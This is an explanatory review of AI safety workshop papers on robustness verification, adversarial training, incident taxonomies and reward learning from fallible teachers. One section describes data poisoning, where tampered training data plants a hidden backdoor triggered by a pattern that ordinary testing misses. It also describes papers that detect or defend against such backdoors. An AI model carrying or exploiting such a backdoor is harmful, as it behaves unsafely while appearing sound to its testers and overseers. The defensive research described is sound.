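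Researchers have since used uncertainty to make agents safer as well as to monitor them. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) adjusted an agent's caution according to how uncertain its estimates of danger were. This reduced safety violations by about 40%, with similar or higher rewards. A safety case would still have to show that the remaining violations were acceptable.

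### Datasets, specifications and trust scores

Václav Divis, Tobias Schuster and Marek Hrúz wrote about datasets for driver-assistance systems, organised around the domain in which a car will drive. Chenyang Yang and colleagues proposed capabilities, the specific things a model should be able to do, as a basis for better engineering. For a pedestrian detector, one capability might be recognising a person partly behind a parked car, which engineers could test separately instead of relying on overall accuracy.

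Alberto Huertas Celdrán and colleagues presented a framework for scoring the trustworthiness of supervised models. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, by Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, described the Confiance.ai approach, which breaks trustworthiness into attributes such as accuracy and explainability, scores each from 0 to 1 and combines the scores. With a plain average, a system that scored 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for robustness would get 0.6, the same as a system that scored 0.6 for both, though the first might be far too fragile to use. Mattioli and colleagues suggested a formula that accounts for how attributes interact, but were still working on that step.

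### Finding causes in public incident reports

Engineers can also learn from systems that have already failed. Airlines have to report incidents, and investigators publish their findings. AI companies had no such duty in 2023, so Pittaras and McGregor looked for the causes of failures in public reports, mainly news articles. Their paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems allegedly caused harm or nearly did.

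Their taxonomy, GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures), classifies what a system was for, how it worked and what technical problem led to the harm. Annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. A "known" cause is therefore an annotator's confident judgement, which the company may never have confirmed. Annotators link each label to a passage in a report and can explain their reasoning, so others can check the label.

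Pittaras and McGregor worked through the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up other translation failures, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". News reports that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks for translation support the label "neural network" for the method.

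The causes require more inference. One report said that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine. Pittaras and McGregor used this, the similar cases and expert knowledge of translation systems to choose two labels, limited training data and distributional bias (skewed patterns in the data). Both are plausible, but the reports did not describe the data Facebook had used. Consulting earlier cases helps when information is scarce, but one wrong guess can then influence the next.

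Pittaras and McGregor first applied the taxonomy to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Fifty-one percent of the labels were only "potential". Each incident had an average of 3.8 technical causes but only 1.2 goals, since one failure often has several contributing problems. Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes if it required new labels and three to five minutes otherwise. They did not report how often annotators working separately chose the same labels, so it is hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

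The database adopted GMF and used it for a "Risk Checklists" feature, which lets developers look up past failures of systems like theirs. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that annotators had classified 188 of more than 750 incidents by September 2024. The database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most reports still had only basic information, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe GMF as one of several taxonomies that the database hosts, none of which covers all its incidents.

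The most common "known" cause on the database's GMF page is generalisation failure, with 68 incidents, in which a model did badly on inputs beyond those it had learned from. The count covers only what annotators found in the incidents they happened to classify, so it is weak evidence of how often AI systems fail in this way.

Generative AI exposed a larger limitation of GMF, which is designed to identify technical failures. A deepfake used for fraud may come from a system that worked as its developers intended, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the taxonomy doesn't suit such cases. It is also hard to apply to harm that continues for years, during which the system may change.

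Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, showed how common misuse is in public reports. They cited GMF as earlier work on incident data but developed their categories from a different taxonomy. Of 499 generative AI incidents, 301 involved a problem with how people used the system, including 198 cases of malicious use, while 118 involved a problem in development or evaluation, such as a model making up facts. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system. A better model would therefore not have prevented many of these harms, and a safety case that covers only technical failures would leave them out.

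These figures also depend on what gets into the news. Li and colleagues warned that reporters may favour striking cases such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find internally. Gradual harms seldom appear because the databases record single events. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. They also cautioned that their data show which failures and harms occur together, but not whether those failures cause the harms.

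Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a draft of the European Union's AI code of practice under which developers would give authorities a root-cause analysis after a serious incident. But outsiders could learn from those analyses only if someone published them.

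## Papers on robustness, verification and reward learning

Engineers can test a machine learning component on only some of the inputs it will receive. Several of the other 14 workshop papers sought stronger assurance than testing provides, either by proving that a model's answer would hold or by training models to be harder to mislead. Two more dealt with how a system can learn the right objective.

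### What a verifier proves

Local robustness is a property of a model at one particular input. If f(x) is the model's answer for input x, the model is locally robust there when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. In an image, every pixel may change at once, but none by more than ε.

For example, a classifier might compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 from two inputs and answer "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.3. If each input can change by at most ε, the worst case lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε. The score therefore stays above zero, and the answer stays "yes", for any ε below 0.1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do. But it covers only inputs close to (0.5, 0.3), and it doesn't show that "yes"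 is the right answer there.

Neural networks are harder to verify. Most networks in this research use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If each unit were fixed as on or off, the rest would be a calculation like the one above. But changes within ε can switch units on or off, and 20 units that could be either have more than a million combinations.

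Verifiers usually start by calculating limits on the value of each unit. These limits are often too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a calculation that treats each term separately puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. If the limits still rule out a different answer, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier can split the problem in two, with one unit on in one half and off in the other, and calculate tighter limits for each half. This method, called branch and bound, eventually settles the question, but it can take too long to be practical.

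### Which verifier to use

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, by König, Bosman and colleagues, won the workshop's best paper award. It compared five verifiers that run on ordinary processors. The researchers took 79 image classifiers from earlier research and tried to verify each on 100 images. Of the classifiers, 41 read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 38 classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers set ε to 0.012, about three of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Each verifier ran with its default settings on one processor core, with three gigabytes of memory and an hour per problem. The experiments took 1.69 years of processor time.

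A tool solved a problem if it either proved robustness or found a change that altered the answer. König and colleagues also calculated each tool's Shapley value, which divides the credit for all the solved problems among the tools. If two tools solve the same 100 problems and nobody else does, each gets credit for 50. These are the results for ReLU networks, with 2,500 problems per dataset:

| Tool | MNIST: solved | MNIST: Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: Shapley value |
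|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 618 | 841 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 600 | 76 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 312 | 400 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 265 | 915 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 118 | 307 | 86 |
| At least one tool | 1,913 | | 972 | |

No tool was best at everything. For example, nnenum did well on digits but badly on photographs. So König and colleagues recommended running several tools in parallel, but the gain was modest. With half an hour each, the two best tools for digits solved 1,817 problems, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. For photographs, the best pair solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. In each category of networks with other kinds of units, only one tool solved any problems.

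*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), the longer journal version, reports that 1,744 of the 1,913 solved digit problems were proofs of robustness, compared with only 26 of the 972 solved photograph problems. In the other 946 photograph problems, the tools found a change that altered the network's answer. Many of the tools' failures to solve a problem were unrelated to its difficulty. Every tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph problems because of errors other than running out of time or memory, often because it didn't support the network's structure.

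The journal version added three tools that use graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. Together they solved 2,364 of the photograph problems, but only 102 of those were proofs, so much faster verification had mainly confirmed that the networks were fragile. The tools' strengths were still uneven. BaDNB solved the most photograph problems (2,332) but the fewest digit problems (1,188). König and colleagues repeated the comparison at nine values of ε, from 0.004 to 0.04, and still found no tool that was always best.

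### Verification in 2026

Developers of neural network verification tools compete each year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. PyRAT, the tool that Confiance.ai panellist Augustin Lemesle leads, came third.

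Second place went to vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Their team's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh.

The 94% is an achievement, but it partly reflects the choice of problems. Almost a third of them (1,080) concern very small text classifiers with 128 hidden units. A deliberately simple baseline tool solved 1,551 problems, nearly half the total. Developers can also prepare their tools for the competition's benchmarks, whereas König and colleagues tested how well tools work for someone who uses them as supplied.

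A harder benchmark in the same competition better shows the remaining difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks specifically so that verifiers could prove them robust. With ε at 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer robust for 66.0%. With ε at 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Training for protection against larger changes had greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A wider network for the smaller ε was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but 14.3% of its verification problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

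Verifiers can also be wrong, which matters when a safety case relies on their proofs. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a tool that had a late bug. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer running the network rounds its results. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

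They also adopted a more expressive language for stating properties. The old one couldn't describe properties that involve running the same network twice. The artificial pancreas example requires one, since checking that more insulin lowers predicted glucose means comparing the network's predictions for two doses.

Valency Oscar Colaco and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani's workshop paper was about verifying ensembles of decision trees against combinations of geometric changes, such as rotations. Such changes matter for any camera that tilts or shakes. Even a slight rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, so a proof that allows each pixel to change by only 0.012 doesn't cover it. Proofs for realistic camera movement still seem some way off. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees.

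### Training against the worst case

If a network is fragile, a verifier can only report the fact. Adversarial training tries to fix it by training the network on the most damaging versions of its own examples. Developers look for the network's internal numbers, θ, that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here, x is a training example, y its correct label and δ a change to the example. L is the loss, a penalty for answers that are wrong or not confident enough. The inner part finds the change that makes the loss largest, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data.

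In the two-input example, a common choice of loss for a correct "yes" is log(1 + e^(−score)). The score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55. If ε is 0.05, the worst-case score is 0.15 and the loss is 0.62. Ordinary training would work to reduce the 0.55, and adversarial training the 0.62. Adversarial training could raise the score or shrink the weights, which makes the score less sensitive to changes in the inputs.

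Adversarial training of a neural network takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, because developers have to search repeatedly for the worst change to every example. Some searches need less computation, but with them, accuracy against stronger attacks can suddenly drop to zero partway through training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tried to save money by using fewer examples. Every 20 passes through the data, their method selected a new subset for training. One version, Adv-GLISTER, looked for the subset that would give the best results on separate images under attack. The other, Adv-GRAD-MATCH, looked for a subset that would push the network's numbers in nearly the same direction as the full dataset. They compared both with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, and with Bullet-Train, which saves time by spending more effort on some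 examples than on others. For CIFAR-10, they found:

| Method | Data used | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 100% | 82.7% | 49.1% | 416 |
| Bullet-Train | 100% | 84.6% | 47.9% | 193 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 30% | 75.7% | 42.2% | 138 |
| Adv-GLISTER | 30% | 77.6% | 41.6% | 121 |
| Adv-GLISTER with Bullet-Train | 30% | 79.2% | 40.8% | 73 |

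Only a few of Li and colleagues' comparisons support their abstract's claim that accuracy was similar or superior to training on all the data. Adv-GLISTER was 3.45 times as fast as TRADES but five percentage points less accurate on normal images and more than seven points less accurate under attack. Doubling the number of passes recovered less than one of those seven points. Bullet-Train alone was more than twice as fast as TRADES and lost only about one point under attack.

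Li and colleagues' main comparison also does not include a randomly chosen subset of the same size. This would have been a useful check, because they mention an earlier data selection method that did worse than random selection. The paper makes a good case that developers can trade some robustness for speed, but it makes a weaker case that these ways of choosing the data are worth the effort.

Accuracy under attack is also weaker evidence than a proof. The 49.1% for TRADES means that a standard collection of attacks failed on those images, but a better attack might succeed on some of them. Bosman, Berger and colleagues later used verification to measure the largest change each image could withstand (0.1 in the two-input example). They found that adversarial training improved the distribution of these limits in most cases, on both test and training images.

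### Poisoned data and other attacks

Adversarial training protects a model against altered inputs, but someone may have tampered with the training data instead. A model can learn a backdoor from such data, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because the test images don't contain the pattern, so the model can score well and still be unsafe.

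Three workshop papers addressed this problem. Soumyadeep Pal and colleagues investigated how self-training tolerates poisoned data. In self-training, a model labels new examples and then learns from them, so it depends less on labels from outside sources. Khondoker Murad Hossain and Tim Oates looked for signs of a backdoor in a network's weights using matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of numbers into simpler parts. Chen Chen and colleagues presented an algorithm for training a clean model on poisoned data.

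Other papers in the programme were about attacks on particular kinds of model. Salah Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated the robustness of chest X-ray classifiers. Weimin Zhao and colleagues evaluated generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, as a way to make a classifier more robust. Teddy Ferdinan and Jan Kocoń wrote about protecting models that adapt to individual users.

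How much a robustness test proves depends on what the attacker knows. Soumyendu Sarkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning for black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman studied white-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents, in which the attacker has access to the target's internals. A system that withstands a black-box attack may still fail a white-box one, so a safety case should state which kind the engineers tried. Sumanta Dey and colleagues worked on a safety-oriented method for optimising a reinforcement learning agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

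### Learning from fallible teachers

A robust agent can still pursue the wrong objective, as when a warehouse robot is rewarded only for speed. Reward learning is meant to avoid this, usually by asking people which of two examples of behaviour they prefer. But people make mistakes in these comparisons, some more often than others.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, studied how a system should choose whom to ask. They assumed that a teacher prefers option a to option b with probability

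1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_a − r_b))),

where r_a and r_b are the true rewards and β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher is guessing, and as β grows the teacher almost always picks the better option. For a reward gap of 1, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and a teacher with β = 5 does so 99% of the time.

The more reliable teacher shows more accurately which option is better, but a robot also needs to know how much better. For example, a robot that knows avoiding a worker is better than saving a second may still have to decide how many seconds a small reduction in risk is worth.

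The system can estimate the size of the gap from how often the teacher makes mistakes. Suppose the gap is either 1 or 2. In 100 comparisons, the teacher with β = 1 would make about 27 mistakes if the gap were 1 and about 12 if it were 2, so the two are easy to tell apart. The teacher with β = 5 would make about one mistake in 150 comparisons if the gap were 1 and one in 22,000 if it were 2, so after 100 comparisons the system would probably have seen no mistakes either way.

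The system can learn even from one answer. If it starts out treating both gaps as equally likely, and the teacher with β = 1 picks the worse option, the probability that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 69%. Too much noise doesn't help, because a teacher who is only guessing makes mistakes equally often whatever the gap. The most informative teacher in this model for measuring gaps close to 1 has a β of about 2.4.

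Barnett and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. The system keeps a probability for each possible reward function. For each pair of options, it calculates how much each teacher's answer can be expected to improve its estimate, asks the teacher with the highest expected improvement, and updates the probabilities. They proved that with enough random comparisons the system will settle on the true reward function, as long as it did not rule that function out at the start and every teacher's β is positive and finite. The proof excludes perfect teachers because their answers reveal only the order of the options.

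They tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations, using 21 simulated teachers with β between 0 and 4. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness and spiciness and either did or didn't cater for vegans. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, the algorithm learned the rewards more accurately than methods that always asked the most reliable teacher, chose one at random or always asked one with β = 1. It tended to ask reliable teachers first, to find out which features were good or bad, and noisier ones later, to find out how much each feature mattered.

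All the teachers were simulated and followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumed. The algorithm's biggest weakness is that it has to know each teacher's β in advance. A teacher's answers depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so a teacher with β = 1 facing a gap of 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 facing a gap of 1. If the algorithm is wrong about β, it will also be wrong about the size of the gap, and more answers from the same teacher won't correct the error.

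Barnett and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and two others. Real people have systematic biases, which don't average out like random mistakes, and they have different preferences. An algorithm that assumes everyone shares one reward function would wrongly treat a preference for mild food over spicy food as a mistake.

In their workshop paper, Saaduddin Mahmud, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein described REVEALE, which uses explanations both to learn rewards and to verify them. Verification matters because a reward function that agrees with every answer people have given so far may still be wrong in situations nobody asked about. For example, if slow robots in the training examples always kept their distance from people, a system could learn to reward slowness instead of distance. An explanation such as "it stayed away from the worker" can help because it gives a reason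 for the preference, which the choice alone does not.
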